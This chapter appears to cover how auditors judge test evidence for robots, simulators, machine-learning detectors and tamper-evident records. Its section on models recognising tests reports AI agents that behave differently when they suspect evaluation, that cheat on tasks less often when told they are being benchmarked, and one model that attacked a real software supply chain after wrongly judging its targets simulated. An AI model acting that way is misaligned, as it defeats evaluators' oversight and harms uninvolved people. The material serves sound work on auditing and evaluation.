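The mine drone's developers can't prove that it detects people, but they can fly it past real or simulated people and count how often it reacts. Much of the evidence about perception and physical behaviour comes from runs like these. An auditor can use a run only if the record shows what the developer was testing, the conditions, and the results, including any failures.

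### What a test record needs

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on robot testing, divides a test case into four parts: the starting state, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. A robot's starting state includes its position, its estimate of that position, its map, and the settings of the hardware or simulator, so two runs with the same command can be different tests.

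The table shows what a full record might contain for one of the pump-hall robot's two failed stopping tests.

| Field | Entry for run 212 | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R1: stop at least 0.5 metres from any person | Which claim the result bears on |
| Pass criterion and its date | Gap of at least 0.5 metres, bumper to person; 2 March | Whether the developer changed the target after seeing the results |
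| Scenario | Worker crouching behind a pump; robot at 1 metre per second | Whether the run falls within the ODD |
| Versions | Software release 2.3; serial numbers of scanner and brakes | Whether the tested robot matches the released one |
| Random seed | None, because this was a physical run | Whether a simulated run is repeatable |
| Raw log | Scanner, speed and brake data, with calibration files | Whether the result follows from the measurements |
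| Result | Fail: gap of 0.2 metres | Whether the summary is accurate |
| Place in series | 212 of 400, with no run left out | Whether any failures are missing |

A random seed is a starting number from which a simulator generates chance events such as sensor noise. Runs with the same seed and software should produce the same events. The European Commission requires manufacturers to be able to repeat runs of models that involve chance exactly.

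It matters when the pass criterion was set, because a developer who has already seen a 20-centimetre gap in a test may be tempted to set the minimum at 15. The European Commission prevented this for automated valet parking in March 2026 by having the approval authority set the pass and fail criteria.

Small omissions from the raw log can make a result unusable. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging evidence from test environments, gives the example of a robot gripper with a complete record of contact forces but no calibration file. Without that file, the record may not support a claim that the contact was safe.

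### A record of 4,000 simulated runs

Nobody can fill in such a table by hand for thousands of runs. In *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026) extended the open-source testing framework ROBOVAST to do it automatically. They tested a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, on paths of about 10 metres through five indoor maps in the Gazebo simulator.

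For each run, the software recorded the map, the start and goal positions, the obstacles, the random seeds, the robot's settings, the software and computer used, the times, the raw log and the result. It linked these in the PROV format, which DesCert also used. The whole campaign came to 307,127 triples. A reader can list every input file behind a scenario with one query and get the scenario's failure rate with another.

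The robot failed in 290 of the 4,000 runs, or about 7%. In 80 of these, it started too close to a wall and had a start-up error. In two other configurations, it ran into an obstacle in 19 of 20 runs, although it had room to pass. A developer could reasonably argue that the 80 start-up errors were faulty tests. But excluding them would lower the failure rate to 5.4%, so the developer should set the rule for excluding runs before the campaign begins and keep the excluded runs in the record.

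Ortega and colleagues distinguish between repeating a campaign with the same input files and reproducing it independently from its documentation. Their records should be enough for repetition, since the scenario files specify every value and both the data and the code are public. However, they report no independent rerun, so the study shows that an outsider can retrieve the inputs but not that they would get the same results.

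The description of the campaign also doesn't account for all 400 configurations that the paper reports. It lists five maps, ten paths per map, two obstacle densities and two values for the robot's radius, which makes 200. There may be a simple explanation, and a reader can look for it in the published data.

### From the ODD to a set of scenarios

Even perfect records of 400 runs don't show that the runs tested the right scenarios. To choose scenarios, developers usually start from the ODD and work out what the system could meet there. The European Commission distinguishes between nominal scenarios, which are ordinary traffic; critical scenarios, such as low sun blinding a camera; and failure scenarios, in which a component breaks. For the pump-hall robot, these might be a worker walking past, a worker stepping out from behind a pump, and a brake fault.

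The developer then gives each scenario exact values. In one of the Commission's tests, a cyclist crosses at 15 km/h. Other tests check that the vehicle does not overreact by braking hard for a manhole lid or a small branch. The ODD and the vehicle's abilities determine which tests apply. For example, a vehicle that never changes lanes can skip the lane-change tests.

Coverage is the share of the listed conditions, or combinations of them, that the tests include. Suppose the pump-hall developer lists four conditions:

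- The floor is clean or dusty.
- The robot is empty or loaded.
- The person is standing, approaching or crossing.
- The person is in the open or behind a pump.

These four conditions have 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, few enough to test them all. Ten conditions with three values each would have 59,049. Engineers therefore often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from different conditions occurs together in at least one run. For the four conditions above, six runs are enough.

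| Run | Person | Floor | Robot | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | Clean | Empty | Open |
| 2 | Standing | Dusty | Loaded | Behind pump |
| 3 | Approaching | Clean | Empty | Behind pump |
| 4 | Approaching | Dusty | Loaded | Open |
| 5 | Crossing | Clean | Loaded | Open |
| 6 | Crossing | Dusty | Empty | Behind pump |

These runs cover all 30 pairs but only 6 of the 24 combinations, so the developer could truthfully report either 100% or 25% coverage.

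The remaining gaps can be dangerous. Suppose a loaded robot on a dusty floor decelerates at only 0.9 metres per second squared, and a pump delays detection until the person is 3.5 metres away. The robot passes run 3, where it needs 3.38 metres and has 3.5, and run 4, where it needs 3.61 metres and has 4. But if someone approaches from behind a pump while the robot is loaded and the floor is dusty, the robot needs 3.61 metres and has only 3.5. It stops 39 centimetres from the person, which violates R1, and none of the six runs would reveal this.

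Testing all 24 combinations would reveal it but would still miss the crouching worker, because posture isn't on the list. An auditor should therefore check how the developer chose the conditions before considering the percentage. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed in April 2026 that assessors under the UN rules could name situations missing from a manufacturer's tests and request more evidence.

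### How a developer shows that a simulator is credible

Developers can try to fill such gaps with simulation, which lets them run thousands of near-collisions without hurting anyone. But Chur and colleagues note that friction, sensor noise and materials that bend are hard to simulate accurately. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot arm that passes a large set of simulated tests, then makes unsafe contact in reality. The simulation idealises how the gripper flexes and leaves out the small timing errors of a real computer. Some AI systems can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

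Part 4 of Annex III to Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer should show that a simulator is good enough for its purpose. The March 2026 amendment left this part unchanged.

The manufacturer first describes the simulator's purpose, assumptions and known limits. How closely an assessor examines the simulator depends on how badly someone could be hurt and how much the simulated results influence the driving system.

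The next step is verification, which checks that the software calculates what its designers intended. Engineers can compare its output with the answers to problems that have exact solutions, estimate rounding errors, and search for inputs that produce absurd behaviour. They also vary each input slightly to find which affect the result most.

Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The manufacturer chooses the quantities to compare, such as speed or the moment braking begins, and a threshold for acceptable agreement. The Commission sets no figure for this threshold, but the manufacturer has to justify the one it chooses.

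The manufacturer must then estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and its simplifications of reality, and calculate how this uncertainty affects the result. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin.

Even a good simulator can mislead someone who doesn't know its limits, so the manufacturer must document the training of those who validate the simulator and those who use it. The regulation confusingly states that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Taken literally, this means the authority must make up its own mind. It more likely means that the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgment with its own, since the previous sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's account of how it ensures competence.

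All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", which must accompany the version of the simulator it describes. The manufacturer must also keep every version that produced data for certification. The authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete simulator.

### Comparing simulated and measured stops

The pump-hall robot's simulation credibility file compares 50 simulated stops with 50 real ones from the same two starting speeds. Before the tests, the developer decided that the average difference must not exceed 5 centimetres at either speed.

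| Speed | Pairs of stops | Average simulated distance | Average measured distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres per second | 25 | 0.24 metres | 0.25 metres | 1 centimetre |
| 1 metre per second | 25 | 0.70 metres | 0.74 metres | 4 centimetres |

If the standard deviation of the differences at full speed is 2 centimetres, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about 3.2 to 4.8 centimetres. The simulator passes, but its error is not due to chance and makes the robot look safer than it is.

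For single stops, about 95% of the differences should lie between 0 and 8 centimetres if they follow a normal distribution. The design allows a stopping distance of 0.80 metres, so a simulated stop should count as a pass only if it is 0.72 metres or shorter. With this margin, the developer can use the simulator for ordinary stops at up to 1 metre per second on a floor like the one in the tests, but 25 tests are too few to rule out rare bad stops.

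The result doesn't justify relying on simulated stops at 2 metres per second. The error quadrupled when the speed doubled, as it would if the simulated brakes were too strong. If this pattern continued, the error at 2 metres per second would be 16 centimetres, but the wheels might also start to slip. The comparison also didn't cover dusty floors, heavy loads or the scanner. The developer therefore can't use this simulator to assess the dangerous combination from the coverage example and needs physical tests instead.

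The developer could instead weaken the simulated brakes until the averages match, which engineers call calibration. Checking the adjusted model would require new physical stops, because the model would already fit the old ones.

### Four credibility frameworks

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 take an approach similar to that of the EU regulation. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft also required manufacturers to show the credibility of track and road tests. This is sensible, because a badly calibrated test track can also mislead an auditor. GlobalAutoRegs records an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

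Two older frameworks come from outside vehicle approval. NASA-STD-7009B is NASA's standard for models and simulations. The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which Oberkampf and colleagues introduced in 2007, rates a simulation's maturity in six areas. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) compares both with the EU regulation and two industry frameworks.

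| Framework | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Management, team, data, verification, validation, uncertainty | General; no numerical thresholds for agreement |
| UN rules of 2026 | Credibility of simulation, track and road tests | UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force |
| NASA-STD-7009B | Data traceability, verification, validation, technical review, process management | Needs a new review after every change, so best suited to highly critical models |
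| PCMM | Geometry, physics, code checks, solution checks, validation, uncertainty | Mainly suits 3D models |

A PCMM rating quickly shows where a model is weak, while the EU regulation is more useful for deciding what to put in a trust package. None of these frameworks can replace a comparison like the one for stopping distances.

In a review published in June 2026, Barbedienne and colleagues, who include engineers from Renault and Stellantis, found that the frameworks rely largely on what the model's developer reports about it, with few ways to check independently. This is especially a problem when a supplier delivers a model in a form that hides how it works. The criticism is slightly unfair to the EU regulation, which allows the authority to run physical tests but doesn't require them.

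### When credible models are joined together

More seriously, all five frameworks in the review assess single models, but developers usually join several into one simulation. Small errors that are acceptable in each model can add up, and connecting the models can make an error larger.

The pump-hall robot's brake model passed with an error of 4 centimetres. If the real robot needs 4 centimetres more than the model predicts to brake from 1 metre per second, it also takes 0.08 seconds longer to stop. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers another 13 centimetres in that time. When the developer connects the brake model to a model of a walking person, the error in the final gap between robot and person is therefore 17 centimetres, which exceeds the 8-centimetre allowance from the stopping tests.

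The EU regulation mentions validation of the integrated system as one of several options, so a manufacturer could validate only the parts. Comparing the whole simulation with reality is also often difficult, because early in a project there is no complete vehicle to test, and suppliers may not share their data.

Barbedienne and colleagues looked for ways to measure how much each model affects the final result. Sensitivity analysis varies one or more parameters, but it doesn't show how much a whole model matters. AI researchers sometimes remove part of a neural network to find out what it does, but removing a brake model from a simulation would leave the next model without an input. The review suggests replacing a model with a cruder version instead, but doesn't test the idea.

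A forthcoming international standard, which had reached the final draft stage, may help. According to ISO, it sets criteria for assessing whole virtual test environments and leaves individual models to be assessed by other methods.

### Combining tests, simulations and proofs

Comparing a simulation's results with those of other methods can also reveal errors in the simulation. The Bristol researchers studied the table-leg robot, BERT 2, using formal verification, simulation and experiments with the real robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that they used the results of each method to improve the models or requirements of the others.

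Formal models, simulations and experiments complement one another. In a formal model of the handover, the person's grip might be either right or wrong, while a simulation can add moving bodies and noisy sensors. An experiment uses real hands and sensors, but people get tired, so it allows far fewer runs.

Suppose an experiment showed that BERT 2's pressure sensor sometimes reports a firm grip when the person has only brushed against the table leg. The researchers could add this error to the formal model and run the model checker again. If the checker found a sequence in which the robot drops the leg, they could try that sequence in simulation and then on the robot with a soft object.

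Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. If the proof and the simulation both assume that the pressure sensor is always right, their agreement is no evidence that it is. Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for such cases: a claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Under this rule, a million simulated handovers can't make up for having no test of the real sensor.

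The BERT 2 task was also narrow. The workshop report lists extending the approach beyond such tasks as an open problem.

When methods give conflicting results, the developer should first check that they all tested the same requirement and software version and used the same units, then try to reproduce the failure with the method that missed it. A failure on the real robot that never appears in simulation, even from the same starting conditions, suggests that the simulator leaves something out. The developer shouldn't settle the conflict by majority vote, because a proof and a simulation can share the same mistake, or assume that the physical test is right, because it can have a faulty sensor.

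The developer may need to fix the code, the model, the simulator, the test equipment or the requirement, and then has to repeat every check that relied on the faulty part. A changed requirement needs its own justification, as in the debris study. If nobody can find the cause, the developer should base the safety claim on the worse result and list the disagreement among the open risks.

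## Evidence for components that learn from data

An engineer can find and fix the line of brake-control code that makes a robot stop too late, but there is no such line to fix when a trained network overlooks a pedestrian. The network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and much the same code could sort photographs of cats. The network detects pedestrians because of its weights, often millions of numbers that a training program adjusted until the output matched a set of labelled examples. An auditor who followed a trace link from "detect pedestrians" to the source code would therefore learn almost nothing, even though the link would be accurate.

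### A chain that runs through data

The developer can replace that link with a longer chain. Suppose a driverless shuttle follows a fixed route through a town, and a network finds pedestrians in its camera images.

| Link | Entry for the shuttle | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Stop for any pedestrian on or near a crossing | The hazard analysis missed a danger |
| Performance requirement | Miss at most 1% of pedestrians; a miss means no detection by 30 metres | The shuttle needs more than 30 metres to stop |
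| Data requirement | Day and night, dry and wet, people on foot and in wheelchairs | The list leaves out something on the route |
| Dataset | 200,000 labelled images from recorded drives | The labels are wrong |
| Training run | Network design, settings, random seed and final weights | The log describes a different model |
| Evaluation | 5,000 pedestrians who were not in the training data; 35 missed | The test images are too similar to the training images |
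| Limits on use | Dry daylight only | The shuttle can't tell that it has started to rain |

The step from the system requirement to the performance requirement loses the most meaning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) translates "identify pedestrians" into measurable conditions, such as placing a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position. A computer can check that condition, but a distance in pixels doesn't measure danger. The same number of errors can also carry different risks, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more serious than reading it as 30.

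AMLAS, the companion to York's SACE method, divides the work into six stages.

| Stage | Main artifacts it leaves |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Performance and robustness requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; data generation log; validation results |
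| 4. Model learning | The model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Verification results; log of how the team kept its test data separate |
| 6. Deployment | Log of expected errors; integration test results |

Robustness here means that the model still works when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for instance on a flooded road. Each stage also produces a written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in an emergency-braking system and reports that the process results in 34 artifacts.

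AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. If the shuttle's hazard analysis omitted cyclists, the shuttle might still hit one even after the developer had completed all six stages.

### What 35 misses in 5,000 show

The shuttle's detector missed 0.7% of the pedestrians in the test set. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 0.97%, so the detector narrowly meets its 1% limit. The results for particular groups are much less certain.

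| Group | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 35 | 0.70% | 0.49% to 0.97% |
| Dry daylight | 4,250 | 25 | 0.59% | 0.38% to 0.87% |
| Night | 600 | 8 | 1.3% | 0.58% to 2.6% |
| Rain | 250 | 3 | 1.2% | 0.25% to 3.5% |
| Wheelchair users | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |

The groups overlap because 100 encounters took place in rain at night. Dry daylight makes up 85% of the test set, so the overall rate mostly reflects performance in those conditions. On a winter timetable with 60% of encounters in the dark, the same results would imply a miss rate of about 1.05%, which is over the limit.

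The perfect score for wheelchair users is the weakest evidence in the table. By the 3/n rule, which is slightly less strict than the intervals above, the developer would need to test about 300 wheelchair users with no misses to show a miss rate below 1%. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would detect all 300 only 22% of the time, so a realistic test needs more people and has to allow for some misses.

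The developer can respond to the night and rain results by keeping the shuttle in its depot in those conditions. A limit on use won't solve the problem with wheelchair users, because nobody can keep them off the pavement. The developer has to collect more recordings of wheelchair users, slow the shuttle down, or add a sensor that detects obstacles without recognising them as people.

These intervals also assume that the encounters are independent. If the camera took 20 images of each pedestrian, the developer could report 100,000 test images and a much narrower interval, but a person in a dark coat may well be hard to see in all 20. The same problem affects a remedy that Hawkins and colleagues describe, in which the system takes a majority vote over several consecutive images to compensate for errors in single images. If a detector were wrong on 20% of single images and its errors were independent,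 a vote over five images would cut the error rate to about 6%, but voting doesn't help if the dark coat causes the error in every image.

An auditor should also ask how the team set the detection threshold. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a score and reports those above the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but makes the shuttle brake for more shadows. The same weights can therefore pass or fail the 1% requirement depending on the threshold, so the test result applies only to the threshold recorded in the development log.

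### Lineage, labels and leakage

Data lineage is the record of where each sample in a dataset came from, who labelled it, how the developers altered it, and which training runs used it. Without it, a developer who finds a batch of bad labels can't tell which models were trained on them. Hashes and signatures can tie these records to particular files, including the model files.

Lineage also shows whether reused data suits the new use. Hawkins and colleagues discuss JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians with detailed labels but a limited range of crossings. A developer who reuses it may have to explain why those crossings are relevant. They also cite a kidney failure model trained on data in which 93.6% of patients were male. A requirement for balanced data could have revealed this imbalance before training.

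A dataset, like a set of test scenarios, can rarely include every combination of conditions, so under AMLAS developers should look for the gaps systematically and justify the ones they leave.

People judge the network against the labels, so labelling errors can distort both training and testing. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three eye specialists labelled retinal images. When the researchers replaced majority-vote labels with labels the specialists had agreed on through adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30%.

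Labellers and networks can also overlook the same people. Suppose the shuttle's labellers failed to mark 25 pedestrians in dark clothing, and the detector missed them too. Those 25 would not appear in the results. Including them would make it 60 misses out of 5,025, or about 1.2%, and the detector would fail. An auditor can look for this by having a second team label a random sample, ideally with help from another sensor.

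Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the people or programs that build the model. The simplest case is a random split of video frames, which puts one image of a pedestrian in the training set and an almost identical image in the test set. The developer can prevent this by keeping each recording, along with any altered copies, entirely in one set.

A team can also leak test data by using it too often. Suppose 20 candidate detectors all have a true miss rate of exactly 1%. Each has roughly a one in 40 chance of appearing to meet the limit on a test of 5,000 pedestrians. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be nearly 40%.

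AMLAS therefore uses three datasets. Developers build models with the first and choose between them with the second. A separate team keeps the third, the verification data, hidden until the developers consider a model ready. The verification team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, so its dataset should include more difficult cases than ordinary driving would. A miss rate measured on that dataset doesn't estimate the miss rate on the route, so the shuttle's developer also needs a representative sample.

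### Changes after deployment

The town and the camera will change after the tests. People may start riding a new kind of scooter, and the lens will collect scratches. Both are examples of drift, a change in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answers. Drift can make a detector worse even if its weights stay the same.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend monitoring whether inputs remain close to the training data and whether key assumptions still hold. In one of their examples, a car measures the light level and hands control to its driver when it gets too dark. A driverless shuttle has no driver to take over, so it needs another safe response, such as stopping at the next suitable place.

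Measuring the miss rate in service is harder, because a detector leaves no record of the people it misses. The developer can have staff label a sample of recordings, but small samples reveal drift slowly. If the rate doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%, a weekly sample of 200 pedestrians would contain about three misses instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be chance. Over ten weeks, the total would be about 28 instead of 14. If the developer responds by retraining the network, the new weights need their own evaluation.

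### Guidance for cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Like AMLAS, it connects safety requirements to data, testing and an assurance argument. It also fits this work into two existing car standards: ISO 26262, on hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without one. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

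Aviation regulators began with systems that assist a person. Chance and colleagues describe a concept paper from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning at this level. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to systems that work with a person as a team, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

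The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It would cover the data and training records that DO-178C leaves out. A developer would need to check its status before relying on it.

AMLAS is the easiest of these to apply outside cars and aircraft, but it is university guidance that no authority has to accept. It also focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before release. All of these documents mainly describe a process, so the shuttle's developer would still have to justify the 1% limit.

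### Gaps that more data may not close

A developer who follows such guidance closely can still have less assurance than engineers expect for conventional safety-critical software. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for the causes of this uncertainty and ways to reduce it. They recommend causal models, which describe what influences what in the system and its environment. They argue that these models allow more rigorous claims about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent, and that they support verification and validation.

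For the shuttle, a list of test conditions might have a single entry for rain. A causal model would separate the effects of rain: drops blur the lens, umbrellas hide people's heads, and wet roads reflect headlights. Reflections are mainly a problem after dark, which is a reason to test rain at night separately. The shuttle's test set has 100 encounters in rain at night. If the detector missed one, the confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the developer would know very little about how well it handles a condition identified as dangerous in the causal model.

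A causal model can account for reflections only if someone knows to include them. The model makes an engineer's understanding easier to check, but it can be wrong wherever that understanding is wrong. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain because the environment and the system are so complex, so they want developers to keep revising the assurance argument and to be open about how strong each claim is.

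### When a model may recognise the test

An AI agent based on a language model can find signs in its instructions and surroundings that a task is a test, whereas a pedestrian detector processes a test image exactly as it would process the same image on the road. Some models recognise a test and behave differently as a result, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls evaluation awareness. A good test result may then show only how the agent behaves when it detects signs of a test.

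AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. One test was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

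The 96% figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was in a test, or that it behaved differently in 96% of the runs. Nor does it show how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. The test could still be a good guide if the suspicion were as common there and had the same effect, but the developer can no longer assume that behaviour in tests will carry over.

If an agent completes 300 tests without a harmful action, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on its rate of harmful actions. Suppose that in 96% of those tests the agent considered whether it was being tested. In the worst case, an auditor would decide that those runs were worthless as evidence, which would leave only 12 and raise the bound to about 22%. The right bound probably lies between these figures, but it can't be calculated from the 300 passes and the 96% alone.

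There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and telling a model about a test is different from the model working it out for itself. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% rate would have badly underestimated the cheating.

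In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

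Bad behaviour in a test is still important evidence. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A mistaken belief that everything is a test can therefore make an agent more dangerous. The researchers recommend that evaluators take such failures seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

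One remedy is to make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that imitates real deployment environments. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has done so. An auditor of an agent should at least ask for the full test prompts, the reasoning logs and a comparison with records of real work. The developer can also restrict what the agent can do, for instance by not giving it the password for the payment system. That protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognised a test.

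## Proving that records are genuine and belong together

An auditor who relies on a test log has to assume that nobody has altered it since the test, and that the machine runs the same software that was tested. Cryptography can almost completely settle whether the log has been altered. It can also help show that the software is the same, but someone still has to inspect the machine.

### From a hash to a public log

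The cryptographic hashes in a trust package's index usually come from SHA-256, a method that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, typically written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. But a forger can replace both the file and its hash if they are stored in the same folder.

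A digital signature makes a record harder to forge. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show when they signed it, because signers can set their own computers to any date.

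To get a reliable date for a file, the developer sends its hash to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. This trusted timestamp shows that the file existed by then, but the file could be much older. If an auditor needs to know that a test log is recent, they can give the developer a new random number just before the tests and ask for it to be included in every log.

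A hash tree combines the hashes of many files in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any file changes the root, so one signature on the root can protect thousands of files.

An append-only public log is a hash tree that anyone can inspect and that grows only by adding entries. *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes two proofs such a log can provide. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log extends an older one, so nobody has removed or changed an earlier entry.

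Logs of this kind already help to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who holds a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the log contains it. If no proof is provided, that is evidence that the log isn't working correctly. A dishonest operator could still show the auditor one log and everybody else another, so independent observers have to compare the roots they receive.

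The same approach is now spreading to other kinds of evidence. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026) explains how a developer can register signed statements about an artifact with a log service, and compares this to using a notary. The service checks that a statement meets its policy before recording it. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which was still a draft in May 2026, describes an interface that compatible services could share.

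### Swapping a test log

Suppose the pump-hall robot's developer wants to protect four artifacts: requirement R1 (A), the stopping-distance model (B), the program for release 2.3 (C) and the log of the 400 stopping tests (D). H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two hashes end to end.

a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d)

r = H(p ‖ q)

On 20 March the developer signs the root, r, gets a timestamp for it and enters it in a public log.

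In May, a forger replaces D with D′, which shows the two failed tests as passes. The hash of the test log is now d′, so q becomes q′ = H(c ‖ d′) and the root becomes r′ = H(p ‖ q′). The developer's signature is for r, so it doesn't match r′. The other three files still have their original hashes, so the auditor can see that only the test log has changed.

But if the forger also holds the signing key, as a dishonest manager at the company might, the forger can sign r′.

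| Check | Forger without the key | Forger with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Files match the hashes in an unsigned index | Passes, because the forger can edit the index | Passes |
| Developer's signature matches the root | **Fails** | Passes |
| Timestamp shows that this root existed in March | **Fails** | **Fails** |
| Root matches the March entry in the public log | **Fails** | **Fails** |

The forger can get a new timestamp and log entry for the forged root r′, but both will date from May, and the original root r will still be in the log. An auditor who finds two roots for release 2.3 can ask to see both test logs.

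If the manager had swapped the log before 20 March, every check would still pass. The developer should therefore register each log within minutes of the test instead of waiting until the package is ready.

The tree also lets an auditor check one file without receiving the others. To check D, the auditor needs only c, p and the signed root. Checking one file in a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

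### A signed record of each step

The tree shows that C and D were in the same package, but not that anyone used C to produce D. For this, a developer can use in-toto (2023), an open specification for recording how people and programs make software. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a link, which records the files the step used (materials) and produced (products). The robot could have three links.

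| Step | Signer | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Programmer | None | Source code, hash s |
| Build the program | Build server | s | Program, hash c |
| Run the stopping tests | Test engineer | c | Test log, hash d |

The auditor's software checks the signature on the layout, then checks that an authorised key signed each link and that the hashes match from one step to the next. If the engineer had loaded release 2.2 by mistake and recorded its hash, the third link would not contain c, and the check would fail.

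This works only if the record includes the materials. If the operator of in-toto's recording tool doesn't list any, the tool signs a link without them. Such a link for the stopping tests would have a valid signature but no connection to release 2.3. The layout should therefore require c as a material of the test step. A hash can't identify a set of brakes, so a record of a physical test still relies on somebody noting the right serial number.

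in-toto doesn't check whether a layout is sensible, so a layout with no code review and an untrusted build server would pass. It also assumes that no two developers conspire to introduce a vulnerability. Attackers can reuse an old layout that hasn't expired, so developers need a separate way to distribute the current one. The in-toto specification recommends separating the software that makes the records from the software that carries out the step. More generally, developers should store evidence where the system under test cannot alter it.

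Developers can make other signed claims, or attestations, with the in-toto Attestation Framework. An attestation contains a statement about an artifact, which it identifies by hash. The in-toto format for test results lists tests that passed, failed or produced a warning separately, so a reader doesn't have to search a long log for failures. That format is still at version 0. in-toto's *Specifications* lists version 1.0 as the stable release of both the framework and the original specification, and a future version of the specification will incorporate the framework.

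### Trusting the build

The link for the build step is only as reliable as the computer that made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a scale for judging that reliability. The table gives the four levels in the Build track of SLSA version 1.2.

| Level | What the developer needs | Tampering it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | An automatic record of how the build ran | None, but it helps to catch honest mistakes |
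| 2 | A hosted build service that makes and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | A service that also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Changes during the build |

A robot program built on an engineer's laptop can't get beyond SLSA Level 1. According to SLSA, forging the record at Level 2 may still be easy, although it would take a deliberate attack. An employee who controls the build steps might be able to get the signing key, which Level 3 is meant to prevent. SLSA version 1.2 also has separate levels for source code.

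The levels measure protection against tampering, not software quality. A Level 3 build of the robot's program would still contain F4, the leftover function that doubles the robot's top speed, if nobody had removed it from the source code.

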